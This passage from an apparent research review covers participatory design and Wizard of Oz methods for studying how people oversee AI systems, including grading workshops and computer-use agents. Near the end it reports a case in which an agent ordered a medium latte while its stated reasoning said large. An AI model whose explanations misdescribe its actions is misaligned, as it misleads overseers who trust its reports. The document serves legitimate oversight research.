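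Community members can also film their own experiences, a method called videovoice. Lu, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) used it in *Counter-Visual Artifacts* to study surveillance in public housing. The videos document what living under surveillance is like, which outsiders rarely see. Videovoice works well for systems that people already live with, but designers who want to hear objections before a system exists still need drawings or acted scenes.

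The blank panel in the comic strips is an easier remedy. It let participants put their own idea into the story before they saw the county's. The researchers still chose the eight topics. They showed the strip about the system's overall purpose last so that participants would understand the system before judging it, but by then participants had spent most of the session discussing its parts without a chance to question its purpose. Kuo and colleagues suggest starting with the purpose for systems at an early stage. They haven't compared their comics with ordinary interviews, so it is unclear how much the drawings added to what a good interviewer would have learned without them.

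### How much say participants get

Participants could redraw every frame of a storyboard and still have no influence on what an agency builds. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examined how much influence participants usually have, drawing on 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design AI and on interviews with 12 of those authors.

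They distinguish four degrees of participation. People who are only consulted state their preferences. At the next level, they discuss options others have defined. Collaborators help create the options, and owners shape the process and decide how it ends. In most of the 80 projects, researchers or developers consulted people but made the important decisions themselves.

| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
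|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Comment on the model, such as its features, goals or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part from the beginning of the project to the end | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

The gap between the first row and the third matters for oversight. In Allegheny County, for example, a supervisor needed an override to drop a case that scored 18 or more. Workers who help design the override form can make it quicker to fill in, but they can't change how often they need it unless they also have a say over the threshold of 18.

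Contact with participants was also usually short. Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values through methods such as interviews, role-play and storyboards, 57 did so only once. One researcher admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Others blamed funding, deadlines and managers' targets. Some projects asked stand-ins instead of the affected people, such as educators who played the part of children.

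Delgado and colleagues warn that a little participation can be worse than none if it only makes a decision that has already been made look legitimate. They don't think every project should hand over control to participants, but they advise researchers to specify in advance which decisions participants can influence.

The zero in the table may partly reflect which papers the review covered. They were about designing AI, so they were unlikely to include a project whose participants had persuaded everyone to drop AI. Some researchers do ask participants whether AI should be used at all. For *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops with 35 people who had been through the child welfare system or worked in it, and asked whether agencies should use predictive tools. According to Kuo and colleagues' summary, both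 community members and social workers had major concerns and wanted fundamentally different kinds of technology. But they were giving their opinions to researchers, and the agencies kept the power to decide.

Lawyers once had far more say in the design of an AI system. From 2006 to 2011, litigators and computer scientists worked together on ways to automate the review of documents for evidence in US civil cases, because digital material was accumulating faster than lawyers could read it. Delgado studied the project with Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, and summarises the study in *An Uncommon Task* (2022).

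The lawyers labelled documents to show the software what to look for, as experts in AI projects often do. But they also helped define the categories and decide how to test the results. They observed how the technical teams gathered requirements and acted on them, and they supplemented the accuracy figures by explaining what was wrong with the output. The organisers commissioned fictional legal complaints and requests for documents to make the tests realistic, and revised the tests as they learned from earlier rounds. The resulting workflow still guided legal technology more than a decade later.

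Such an arrangement could help with one of the problems Bainbridge identified, that operators lack a clear standard for judging a computer's decisions. People who have helped to define what counts as a relevant document or a serious error know what they are checking for. The evidence for this is only suggestive, since a workflow can last because it suits the profession, even if it doesn't help lawyers catch more mistakes.

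The arrangement would also be hard to repeat with homeless applicants. The computer scientists needed the lawyers' expertise, and Delgado stresses that sustained work of this kind depends on institutional support. Participants in the comicboarding study attended a single session and received $60. Some of the service providers were so worried by what they had learned that they later asked the county for improvements, but they had no part in deciding whether it would make any.

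## Co-design with paper prototypes

Most people who help design an AI system have little power over what the organisation finally builds. Scandinavian trade unions wanted more power than this when computers arrived in factories and newspapers in the 1970s and 1980s. Their projects with researchers led to participatory design and to the use of cardboard and paper mock-ups to plan computer systems with the people who would use them at work.

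### Cardboard computers

In *Scandinavian Design* (1992), Pelle Ehn looks back on several of these projects, on which he was a researcher. At a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, Sweden, management was developing a computer system that would split every repair into tiny steps, such as crawling into position or removing a pin. Union representatives sat in the project groups but had almost no influence, because the groups kept to technical details and never discussed how the shop should plan its work. The union set up its own 14-person group and asked researchers to advise it. It demanded that development stop until both sides had agreed on the system's design and use, and management officially accepted this demand. Repair workers then proposed that everyone learn all the stages of a repair and that teams plan their own work.

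The UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, tried both to design new technology and to influence what management bought. Five members of the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union worked with Swedish and Danish researchers on tools for laying out newspaper pages. The researchers started with interviews and diagrams of how information flowed, but the typographers could do little with these. The work went much better once they had models to use. *Co-operative Design* (Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, 2000) lists wooden mice, paper menus, a cardboard laser printer and colour slides that imitated the steps of a task on a screen.

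The printer was an empty box labelled "desktop laser printer". In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. But they had used a proof machine in the days of lead type, and the box helped them imagine a new and better one.

Ehn, who wrote about the mock-ups with the computer scientist Morten Kyng, explains their success with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that people can know things they can't put into words, such as how a clarinet sounds. Typographers could list the steps of making up a page, but they couldn't describe what makes a page look balanced. At a mock-up, they could crop a picture while explaining the work, and show which version of the tool allowed a good page.

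The prototypes' roughness also helped. Anyone can cut a bigger screen out of cardboard, including a typographer who can't rewrite a program. Designers also have less reason to defend a cardboard box than a system they spent a year building.

The newspaper *Aftonbladet* tried out part of the resulting system, but the supplier ran short of capital and sold the rights. Bødker and colleagues consider the methods more important than the tool. They admit that in a later project they were sometimes "seduced by a friendly atmosphere" until conflicts over power surfaced. Ehn had noticed that most users found design work boring and some stopped coming. He borrows three conditions for successful participation from the management theorist Russell Ackoff: it makes a difference to the participants, somebody is likely to carry out the results, and it is fun.

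### The same tradition applied to AI

In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) want to return to these roots because AI now automates intellectual work. Most of them are at Aarhus University in Denmark, which took part in UTOPIA, and one co-author, Susanne Bødker, also worked on that project. They take five principles from the tradition: designers and users should learn from each other, compare several possible futures, study the tools people already have, strengthen groups as well as individuals, and treat design as a matter of democracy.

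Elmqvist and colleagues apply these principles to four difficulties with AI. Developers shape an AI system indirectly, through data and feedback, so users struggle to predict or challenge what it does. Users also lose track of data as it passes through many devices and services. The system may behave in ways nobody planned, so people have to keep deciding what they will accept. Finally, more automation saves effort but leaves fewer chances to correct the system or learn from it. Elmqvist and colleagues argue that the people concerned should help decide how much to automate, because the right amount differs between tasks and communities.

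One of their five cases comes from LEGO, where quality inspectors measure parts to catch production errors. Researchers planned an AI system that would recognise a part and show the inspector where to measure it. They demonstrated glasses that overlay instructions on the wearer's view, along with projections and ordinary displays. The inspectors rejected the glasses, and the project settled on a display in the table surface. In the workshops, the researchers also learned that many errors involved nearly symmetrical parts, so they trained the AI to recognise how such parts were lying. The researchers chose the AI methods on their own, and they had trouble getting inspectors released from work to take part.

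Another case shows why designers should test displays of uncertainty with users. A company gave farmers weather maps that showed the probability of rain and were more accurate than the sharp radar images they were used to. In workshops, the company learned that farmers might mistake the maps' unfamiliar look for a sign of a worse forecast, so it redesigned them as a compromise.

Elmqvist and colleagues illustrated their principles with cases they already knew, so the cases don't test whether participation leads to better AI. They also acknowledge that the tradition depended on strong unions, social democratic governments and fairly homogeneous societies, which many places lack.

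### Twelve people check an AI's grades

A cardboard prototype can't reproduce the ways an AI system fails, and an overseer's job depends on those failures. This limitation mattered less for printers, because typographers knew what a printer should do. In their grading study, Faas and colleagues partly addressed this problem for AI by having participants check a real model's output before they designed anything.

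They ran four workshops with three people each. Two groups consisted of computer science students and two of early-career psychology researchers. All twelve had graded tests before, but hardly any had used AI for it. Each group met twice, for two hours at a time:

1. Participants spent 20 minutes checking the AI's points for the 82 answers. Everything was on paper, and the sheets gave no reasons for the points.
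2. They reflected on their goals, strategies and feelings, and wrote their thoughts on sticky notes.
3. With a moderator, each group arranged its notes into an affinity diagram, which places related ideas together, and used it to work out what an overseer needs.
4. In the second session, each participant wrote down eight ideas for an interface in eight minutes without worrying about whether they were practical. The group then discussed solutions and chose the ones it wanted.
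5. The group had 50 minutes to build a paper mock-up of its ideal interface.

Fifteen seconds per answer is very little time, as one of the programming questions shows. The task was to say when a small function would stop running. The function subtracts two from a number until the number is exactly five, so it stops only for odd numbers from five upwards. One answer said that it stops for every number from five upwards and never for smaller ones. The AI gave this answer zero out of two points. A tutor has to notice that the answer overlooks even numbers, then decide whether the correct part about smaller numbers deserves a point.

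Three of the researchers analysed the video recordings. They attached short labels, or codes, to what participants said and did, and grouped the codes into themes. Two coded the workshops they had run, and the third, who had run none, coded all four. They used reflexive thematic analysis, which treats the researchers' own knowledge as a resource for interpretation. Another team might therefore find different themes in the same videos.

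### Regrading instead of overseeing

People in all four groups began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They soon found that they couldn't finish this way and that the AI saved them no work. One psychologist said, "You still had to read everything". Participants reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless. Some felt so responsible for the grades that they would have finished the job in their free time.

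Regrading is a thorough way to find errors because the tutor forms an independent opinion of every answer. But the tutor can't finish it in 20 minutes, and if there were enough time for it, the university would have little need for the AI.

The set-up probably encouraged regrading. The instructions asked participants to imagine being a tutor and told them, "Your job is to grade a test", before explaining that the AI had already graded it. One participant also blamed the sheets for looking like the exams they used to grade. The finding may therefore be partly due to this wording and layout, although a real university could easily make the same mistakes.

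The instructions also warned participants that such work could be tiring and frustrating, and said that human overseers fail to make AI systems more accurate. This makes the negative feelings harder to interpret.

After thinking it over, participants described three other approaches, all of which involve checking only some of the tests:

- They could look for points the AI shouldn't have given, using what they knew of its strengths and weaknesses. Participants expected more errors in unusual answers and in those with zero or full points.
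- They could look for students who had failed because the AI was too strict.
- They could check the tests that were quickest or most fun to check.

Each approach finds different errors. A tutor who checks only the easy answers may work quickly through those the AI most likely got right, and one who looks only at failing students won't notice undeserved passes.

Participants also felt better about adding points than taking them away. A computer scientist who focused on answers with full points felt bad about deducting any. Someone in the same group who wanted to save students from failing enjoyed the task more and thought extra points did no harm. This attitude is kind, but a university that relied on it would correct harsh grades and leave generous ones alone. Reviewers could therefore become less even-handed when an interface makes oversight feel more meaningful.

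### What the groups put on paper

Faas and colleagues identified four things that participants needed, and the groups' prototypes included features for each.

Participants wanted to understand their role. Two groups decided against an accept or reject choice for each test and included only a button to finish the whole task. One of the design examples has a "change grading" button but no "accept" button. In Baum and Laux's terms, leaving out the "accept" button moves the tutor from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Without that button, nobody can later tell whether the tutor agreed with a grade or never read the answer. Three of the four groups also added reminders to take a break or stop after a certain time.

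They also wanted to understand the AI. Their ideas included confidence scores, explanations, highlights on the words in an answer that decided its grade, and a summary of the AI's general grading policy. One participant wanted to begin with the AI's least confident grades, "where they need me most".

Sorting answers by the AI's confidence helps the tutor only if the AI tends to be less confident in its wrong grades. A paper prototype can't test this, because it looks the same either way. Suppose that eight of the 82 grades are wrong and the tutor has time to read 20 answers carefully. If the tutor picks them at random, about two will have wrong grades. If six of the errors are among the 20 least confident grades, the tutor would do much better to read those answers. But if only one error is in that group, choosing at random would be better.

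The third need was to contribute something meaningful. Participants wanted to add encouraging comments, helpful feedback or smileys for students. They also proposed a separate area for borderline cases, so that nobody would fail unfairly. Two groups included progress bars for small goals, and another group added one but then removed it.

Finally, participants wanted contact with others. One group of computer scientists invented a "Board of Shame", where tutors could share funny or creative answers. This might make a dull job more sociable, and tutors who compare odd answers could notice a type of mistake that the AI keeps making. Students might feel differently about seeing their answers there, but no students took part as the people being graded. The group had been reading answers written by a model, so the idea may have come from their memories of real students.

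Some participants wanted the AI itself to keep them company. One group gave it a human name and appearance and let the tutor chat with it. Another drew a penguin that danced or smiled when a good answer appeared. If the AI decides which answers are good, the penguin's reaction reveals the AI's assessment before the tutor has read the answer.

### From good jobs to good interfaces

Most of these wishes had little to do with catching errors directly, so Faas and colleagues turned to research on what makes a job good. They used the SMART model from Parker and Knight (2024), in *The SMART model of work design*. Its name stands for five characteristics of good work:

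- Stimulating work offers variety and problems to solve.
- Mastery means that workers know what their job is and how well they are doing it.
- Autonomous work lets people influence decisions, timing and methods.
- Relational work involves support from others and contact with the people who benefit.
- Tolerable work avoids overload, contradictory demands and conflict with life at home.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Design Work to Prevent Burnout* explains that the model combines two older ones. The first, from 1976, had five characteristics but left out pressures such as workload. The second, from 2001, covered those pressures, but its list of helpful job features grew to more than 30.

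Parker and Knight found support for the five categories in surveys of 1,107 and 709 working people. In data from 573 people at three points in time, each characteristic predicted later job satisfaction, either directly or through factors such as how meaningful people found their work. In a study of 108 employees, some of the characteristics were also related to how leaders rated their performance. These studies were about whole jobs, and satisfied workers aren't necessarily good at noticing a wrong grade.

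Faas and colleagues went through the five characteristics one by one, asked how the workshop findings related to each, and wrote down what a designer should think about. This gave them twelve considerations, with examples from the grading task:

| Characteristic | Consideration | Example for grading |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills | Offer a mix of exercises, answer lengths and student mistakes |
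| Stimulating | Meaningful oversight | Show borderline cases in their own area |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI | Show its average certainty for each type of exercise |
| Mastery | Understanding the role | Provide "change grading" but no "accept" button |
| Mastery | Feedback | Show how a correction changes the overall results |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing | Let the tutor save a test for later |
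| Autonomous | Choice of method | Let the tutor sort and group the tests |
| Relational | Contact with peers | Let tutors share interesting answers |
| Relational | Contact with affected people | Let the tutor add feedback for students |
| Relational | Relationship with the AI | Let the tutor discuss grades with a human-like AI |
| Tolerable | Manageable workload | Show statistics that help the tutor decide where to spend time |
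| Tolerable | Separate roles | Let the tutor request a new AI grade instead of regrading |

SMART turned a collection of wishes into a checklist that designers can use in other fields. It also draws attention to motivation, which Sterz and colleagues' list of technical features leaves out. But its considerations are deliberately open, so a designer may consider contact with peers and reasonably decide that tutors already have enough of it.

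Several parts of the original model have no consideration of their own. One is autonomy over decisions, though this is partly covered because the choice of method includes how the overseer intervenes. Another is conflict between work and home, which came up when participants talked about finishing the checks at weekends. An interface can remind them to stop working, but only their employer can give them more than 20 minutes for the checks.

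The close fit between SMART and the workshops is weaker evidence because many of the people involved were psychologists. Two of the three researchers who coded the videos were work and organisational psychologists, and they drew on their knowledge of the literature. Half of the participants were psychologists grading an exam in that subject. The psychologists in both groups may have been quick to describe the experience in terms of role clarity and meaningful work.

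### Features that work against each other

Faas and colleagues warn that a feature can help with one consideration but harm another. Their clearest example is a human-like AI. Tutors may enjoy its company and find it easier to ask why it gave a certain grade, but they may also become biased, rely on it too much or grow attached to it. One participant felt safer because they could share responsibility for the outcome with the AI, which is concerning because the overseer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. A participant in another group insisted that someone had to answer for a grade and that "we can't say it is the AI".

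Feedback can also backfire. A counter showing how many tests are unchecked may make the tutor's job feel endless or tempt the tutor to regrade everything. Closer contact with students can make the work more meaningful, but also more burdensome when the tutor can't help them all.

The groups gave up some freedom to keep their role clear. Some removed the tutor's option to change a grade directly, because it encouraged people to go back to grading. In one proposal, the tutor gives the AI additional instructions and asks it to grade the test again. This could be efficient if the AI has misunderstood a rule and made the same error on 30 tests. But if the AI repeats the error, the tutor knows the right grade but can't enter it, and so has lost some causal power. A button for overriding the AI after a failed second attempt might be a reasonable compromise.

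Faas and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the interface isn't always the best way to fix a problem. An employer can make a monotonous job more varied by combining oversight with other tasks, and tutors who see their colleagues all day may not need a social feature.

### How far the workshops can guide designers

The workshops are most convincing as a source of problems and ideas. People in all four groups slipped into regrading, even though they came from two different subjects, so designers have good reason to check whether other overseers do the same. The groups also noticed details that a designer might miss, such as what an "accept" button implies about the job.

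Twelve people between 20 and 32 can't represent overseers in general, and they did the task for only 20 minutes. The researchers told them to think about which strategies would be efficient and enjoyable, and not to worry about doing the task as well as possible. In the second session, the researchers asked them for an interface that would make checking "easier and more fun", so it is unsurprising that the prototypes had smileys and a penguin. People who had to defend their grades to students might have asked for a record of every change instead.

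Grading also differs from many other oversight jobs because a tutor can put a difficult test aside until tomorrow, while someone supervising aircraft or driverless shuttles can't. Faas and colleagues expect their considerations to apply in medicine and law, though they say the importance of each will depend on the job.

The AI was o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers asked it only for points, which may partly explain the strong demand for explanations and confidence scores. In the psychology groups, it graded answers from real exams. In the programming groups, it graded answers that it had been prompted to write at three levels of quality. Real students make stranger mistakes than those in the generated answers, and newer models make different mistakes from o4-mini.

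The participants had less influence than the typographers in UTOPIA. They designed an interface for an imaginary job, with a time limit set by an imaginary professor, and no employer had promised to use the results. The workshops mainly met one of Ackoff's three conditions, the one about fun. The workshops also couldn't show what tutors would want after the novelty had worn off. Some of the same researchers later explored this in a three-month study of tutors at work.

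The main limitation of Faas and colleagues' study is that it recorded what participants wanted without testing whether it would help them. The researchers didn't compare how many wrong grades participants found with and without the features the participants had designed, and they say future studies need to evaluate the effects of individual considerations. Removing the "accept" button might free a tutor to concentrate on the doubtful cases, or it might let errors through because the tutor no longer has to look at every test. Researchers need an interactive prototype to find out.

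## Wizard of Oz studies: simulating the AI before it exists

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person, the wizard, does the work of whichever part of a system doesn't exist yet. For example, to find out whether tutors catch more wrong grades without an "accept" button, researchers need a screen that responds to the tutor and a system behind it that makes mistakes. Building both can take months, so researchers use a wizard to check whether they have the right design before they build it.

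### How a session works

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, used the method to study agents that carry out a request by clicking, scrolling and typing on ordinary websites. Each session went roughly like this:

1. The participant and the researcher sit in separate rooms, connected by a video call. The researcher explains that the team has developed a basic agent and demonstrates it on a timer website.
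2. The participant types a request into a chat window, which turns grey to show that the agent is running.
3. The researcher reads the request and carries it out by hand. The participant watches the cursor move across the web page and thinks aloud.
4. If the participant presses an interrupt button, the agent stops. Otherwise, the researcher finishes the task and posts "task completed" with a keyboard shortcut.
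5. After each task, the participant talks about the experience. At the end, the researcher reveals that a person was playing the agent.

The researchers planned what the agent would do in each task, including where it would fail, because a wizard who improvises makes the agent behave differently for each participant.

Conversations need stricter rules because people can say anything. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Torubarova, Miniota and Pereira (2026) had people discuss ethical dilemmas with a robot head that a wizard controlled from the next room. In two of their three set-ups, the wizard mostly pressed buttons for prepared sentences. Up to four buttons changed with the stage of the conversation, and ten others were always available, for example to agree, ask the person to repeat something or say goodbye. If the wizard pressed one of these ten again, the robot said a different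 sentence, in an order that was the same for everyone. Wizards could also type a reply, as long as this didn't cause long delays. They practised for an hour beforehand and kept out of sight when participants arrived.

The method depends on deception, so researchers tell participants the truth in a debriefing. Otherwise, participants could leave with a false idea of what AI can do. Torubarova and colleagues asked participants whether a human could have been controlling any of the systems, then introduced them to the wizard. This question is useful because participants who suspect a person is behind the machine may be too polite to interrupt it. Cheng and colleagues don't report asking this question.

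### From typed English to a simulated apprentice

The name comes from the story in which a great wizard turns out to be an ordinary man behind a screen. According to *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), researchers first used the technique to test programs that people could speak or write to in natural language. John Kelley developed such programs this way in the early 1980s. A hidden person could answer requests that no computer understood yet, and the designers learned which words people used. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) describes later examples, including simulations of pen-based drawing programs, mixed reality and a spoken city guide.

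*Prototyping an Intelligent Agent through Wizard of Oz* (Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander, 1992) describes a simulated agent called Turvy, played by a researcher behind a screen. Users taught Turvy editing tasks by demonstrating them and by pointing at the relevant data or talking about it. According to a chapter in *Watch What I Do*, the researcher played Turvy as similar in some ways to a human apprentice, but with little background knowledge or understanding of language. The researchers had written down beforehand what they thought they could actually program.

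All the users invented similar commands, and they learned Turvy's language by copying how it spoke. They didn't reliably point out the features that mattered unless Turvy asked. Overseers correcting an agent may likewise fix the result without explaining which detail was wrong. If the system is supposed to learn from corrections, its designers may have to make it ask for the reasons behind them.

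### Simulating the AI or the tool for overseeing it

An oversight study involves an AI system and a tool that helps someone supervise it, and a wizard can simulate either one. Cheng and colleagues simulated the AI, but their interrupt button was real and stopped it.

Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, simulated an assistant for people using a real AI tool. Twenty mechanical engineers designed an engine bracket with the tool, which generates parts from the loads, clearances and materials an engineer specifies. Some of them also had a voice assistant, controlled by a hidden person, that helped them think the problem through. One version only asked questions. Another encouraged planning and sketching and made suggestions. In a third, experts from Autodesk, which makes the software, helped however they saw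 fit. A comparison group had no assistant.

Engineers with an assistant produced more feasible designs. But questions alone were less helpful to people who had already settled on a wrong assumption, and the assistance sometimes increased overreliance.

Because the design AI was real, the engineers had to deal with its actual limits. The weakness is that the help came from people, who understood the task better than software might. A good result therefore shows what a tool could achieve if it were as good as those people. A bad result can be more useful. If a hidden expert flags doubtful grades for a tutor and the tutor still misses them, there is little reason to spend a year building software that flags them less accurately.

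Researchers can also prepare a tool's output in advance instead of having a person produce it live. For example, they can hand-annotate an agent's trace, the record of plans, actions, explanations and screenshots that the agent shows its user.

### A map of what designers have to decide

Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, describe the same 20 sessions as Cheng and colleagues and explain how the sessions fit into a larger project. The team began by examining eleven agents announced in 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer use tool. (Cheng and colleagues count nine, apparently because they count two agents with two versions each only once.) The team watched demonstrations and tried each available agent for 30 minutes. Eight designers, engineers and researchers then criticised the team's first list of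 themes.

The result was a taxonomy of 21 design considerations. Seven are about how people make requests, and four are about what people understand of the agent's abilities, reach and risks. The other ten are about seeing what the agent does and being able to stop or redirect it:

| Consideration | What a designer could provide |
|---|---|
| Visibility of actions | A marker where the agent is acting, and a history to look back on |
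| Description of actions | A note of what the agent did and which other tools it used |
| Transparency of reasoning | The agent's stated reasons, sources and uncertainty |
| Preview of next steps | A highlight on the button the agent will press next |
| Presentation of the plan | An overall plan, with any later changes |
| Runtime status | A sign that the agent is running, waiting or finished |
| Intervention during a task | Ways to stop, pause, take over, demonstrate a step or go back |
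| High-impact situations | A warning about the risk and a request for permission |
| Intervention on the plan | A way to edit the plan before or during the task |
| Agent errors | Help with discovering, understanding and recovering from errors |

The team checked this list in 90-minute Wizard of Oz sessions. Half of the participants looked for a holiday home on a rental website, and half shopped for electronics. One task went smoothly. Another was ambiguous, such as a trip to Springfield when several places have that name. In a third, the agent got stuck in a loop while searching for waterfront homes under $500 a night. In a fourth, it seemed to work normally but chose the wrong dates. In other, riskier tasks, the agent made a payment or opened a chat with customer service. Both papers mention six tasks per person, although the published lists have five for each website.

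Cheng sorted 612 quotes from the sessions into the 21 categories and looked for any that needed a new category. Liang checked 103 of the quotes and disagreed with 19 of Cheng's choices, but after discussion they changed only one. They found no new categories and concluded that the sessions had confirmed that all 21 were important.

This is a weak test. The categories are so broad that almost any remark about an agent fits somewhere. Cheng had helped to create them, and Liang could see Cheng's choices while checking them. The researchers had also designed the tasks around the taxonomy, which made people likely to talk about errors and risks. The safety category is based on only three quotes. Both papers acknowledge that the taxonomy leaves out accessibility, a gap that the sessions did not reveal. The test would be more convincing if someone who had never seen the categories grouped the quotes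 and arrived at similar categories.

### What participants wanted to see and stop

The sessions are more useful for what participants said about each consideration, which Cheng and colleagues report in detail. Participants wanted the agent's actions to be visible, but they didn't want to spend time watching them. They liked following the cursor and suggested giving the agent's cursor its own colour. One participant said that in real use, monitoring everything "would not [be] saving a whole lot of time or energy". Many would rather do something else and glance at the agent's progress, or read a short summary at the end. Another participant wanted to be told about decisions, but not about steps like "there's only one button and I'm clicking on it".

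Some participants always wanted to see a plan before the agent started, to check that it had understood them. Others thought plans were worth reading only for long, risky or unfamiliar tasks. If the agent departed from a plan they had approved, participants wanted to know what had changed.

Many participants used the interrupt button when the agent made a mistake or got stuck repeating itself, usually because they wanted to give it a new instruction. One said the button was "definitely not enough" for someone who wasn't watching the screen. Participants wanted the agent to stop and ask before taking irreversible steps. One thought people might let an agent pay for a pizza once it had proved reliable, but would hesitate over larger sums. Another wanted it to fill in everything and stop just before the final click. Participants also wanted to be able to return to the point where the agent had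 gone wrong without starting again, perhaps using a tree diagram of its choices.

Together, these wishes suggest a reasonable design in which the agent works alone and calls the user when something important comes up. This design works only if the agent recognises those moments. Participants also wanted the agent to alert them to its own errors, but the simulation may have misled them about whether it could. When the "agent" chose the wrong dates, the researcher playing it knew they were wrong. A real agent may not detect such a mistake, in which case it would not alert the user.

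### Why a person makes a poor substitute for a faulty machine

Wizards tend to be more competent than the AI they simulate, because they usually understand what the participant means, recognise an odd web page and remember the previous request. When they fail, they fail in human ways. Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro (2025) warn in *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* that such simulations rarely capture the typical limits and behaviour of real AI systems.

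This matters little to a designer who only wants to know where to put the chat window, but it is a serious problem for oversight, because the overseer's job is to find the AI's errors. How hard that is depends on how often the errors happen, what they look like and whether they resemble correct results. The script for the invented shuttle study included one carefully chosen failure, a road closure that looked like a parked van, but a real vision system might confuse things that no scriptwriter would think of.

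The errors in these studies are also too frequent. Participants on the rental website saw the agent fail in two of the five listed tasks, so they had more reason to stay alert than someone who has just watched an agent complete 200 bookings without trouble. Ninety minutes is also too short for people to learn the carelessness that makes reliable systems so difficult to oversee.

Many researchers avoid the problem by leaving errors out. *Wizard of Errors* (Jansen and Colombo, 2022) cites a 2012 review by Laurel Riek, which found deliberate errors in only 3.7% of Wizard of Oz studies with robots.

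### Scripting machine-like errors

Jansen and Colombo built a web tool that helps wizards make mistakes like those of an image recognition system. It offers four kinds, which they adapted from research on recognising handwritten equations:

- In a similarity error, the wrong answer is close to the right one, such as salt for sugar.
- In a wild error, the answer has no apparent connection to the right one, such as a carrot for sugar.
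- In a segmentation error, the system picks out the wrong part of the input, such as a face in the background of a photo.
- In a no-recognition error, the system gives no answer.

Before a study, the designer fills in a table with one error of each kind for every correct answer. For oats, for example, the similarity error is flour and the wild error is carrots. During the session, the wizard chooses an answer and a confidence score, while the tool displays the running accuracy next to a target.

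Ten design students who had all used machine learning in a project tried the tool. They watched a video of someone adding 12 ingredients to bowls on a smart kitchen worktop, and played the part of the system that recognises the ingredients, once with a target accuracy of 50% and once with 70%. On average, they reached 59% and 69%, so the tool did get them to make errors, though they hesitated at first.

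They still chose errors that made sense to a person. Most were similarity errors, and wild ones were rare because they felt unnatural. One student found it weird to give no answer "because I know what it is". They also assumed that the machine would struggle with whatever they found hard. They got coconut oil, which one student admitted never having used, wrong 85% of the time, compared with an average of 32% for the other ingredients.

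The confidence scores are the biggest concern for oversight research. Students tended to give higher scores to correct answers, whereas a real model can give equally high scores to wrong ones. If researchers used such a wizard to test one of the tutors' favourite ideas, checking the AI's least confident grades first, the idea would appear to work very well because the wizard's low scores would have unintentionally marked the errors. Some students also expected the model to detect its own mistakes, much like the participants who wanted an agent to report its own errors.

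Jansen and Colombo suggest having the wizard only identify the ingredient, while the software inserts a set number of errors of each kind at random. The wizard's habits would then no longer affect the errors, but the designer's still would, since someone has to write the table of errors. Random errors also lack the patterns of real ones. A model that fails in poor light will do so repeatedly, and an attentive overseer can learn to expect it.

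The approach also requires a wizard who can recognise the right answer immediately. This is easy with carrots but may be impossible with a medical scan. Jansen and Colombo tested the tool only with people playing the wizard, so they have no evidence yet about how users respond to the errors.

### The wizard's screen changes the result

A wizard also works through an interface, and its design affects what participants experience. Torubarova and colleagues measured this effect with their robot. Each of the 25 participants had three five-minute conversations with the robot, and the wizard used a different interface for each. All five wizards in the study had experience in performing.

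With the most restricted interface, the wizard saw a video of the participant and read an automatic transcript, then chose from the prepared sentences. The second interface added live sound. With the third, the wizard wore a virtual reality headset and spoke freely, and the robot reproduced the wizard's voice and facial expressions.

| | Video and transcript | Live sound added | Headset and own voice |
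|---|---|---|---|
| Average pause before the robot replied | 6.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Participants' overall rating of the robot, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The robot was also much less likely to interrupt people when the wizard wore the headset. Two wizards said they had felt rude when they interrupted participants while using the restricted interface, where they struggled with timing and incorrect transcripts.

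The headset changed several things at once, so it is unclear which of them people liked. It also made the simulation less convincing, since 42% of participants suspected that a human was controlling that version, often because of the voice. The first two interfaces are easier to compare because the wizard had the same buttons in both. Adding live sound alone shortened the pause by four seconds.

This study examined conversation, but timing also matters in studies of oversight. How fast the wizard moves the mouse determines how long a participant has to notice a wrong click and press the interrupt button. If a real agent clicks faster, people who stopped the simulated one in time may fail to stop the real one. A wizard who hesitates before making a planned mistake can also accidentally warn the participant. Researchers should therefore report what the wizard could see and how long each response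 took, and ideally set the delays to match a real system.

### Letting a real model make the mistakes

Designers used to need a wizard because building even a simple AI system took specialists and a lot of time. Now they can describe an agent's behaviour in ordinary language and have an existing model carry it out. Liang and colleagues built a design probe called AgentUXlab to study how people design agents this way.

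In AgentUXlab, a designer draws a diagram of what the agent should do. Boxes represent steps such as showing a plan, asking a question or requesting confirmation, and arrows show when each step should happen, for example when an action is risky. The software turns the diagram into instructions for a language model. The designer can then run the agent on a real website, with buttons to pause, resume or cancel it.

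Fourteen employees of a large technology company, including engineers, managers and a designer, spent 30 minutes creating agents for a coffee chain's website. Some changed their minds about their designs after running the agents. One participant chose to display as much information as possible about every action, then found that this produced "way too much text". Another wanted the agent to ask for a lot of input, but decided after trying it that this was too much work for the user. People can easily approve either idea when they only see it in a storyboard.

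The agents also made unplanned mistakes. One put four croissants in the cart, and the participant, who had switched off previews of the agent's actions, didn't notice. Another participant expected one item at the checkout and was surprised to find four. When someone asked for a large latte, the agent ordered a medium but wrote in its reasoning that the size was large. An overseer who trusted that explanation would have had no reason to check the cart. A researcher playing the agent probably wouldn't have thought to make this error.

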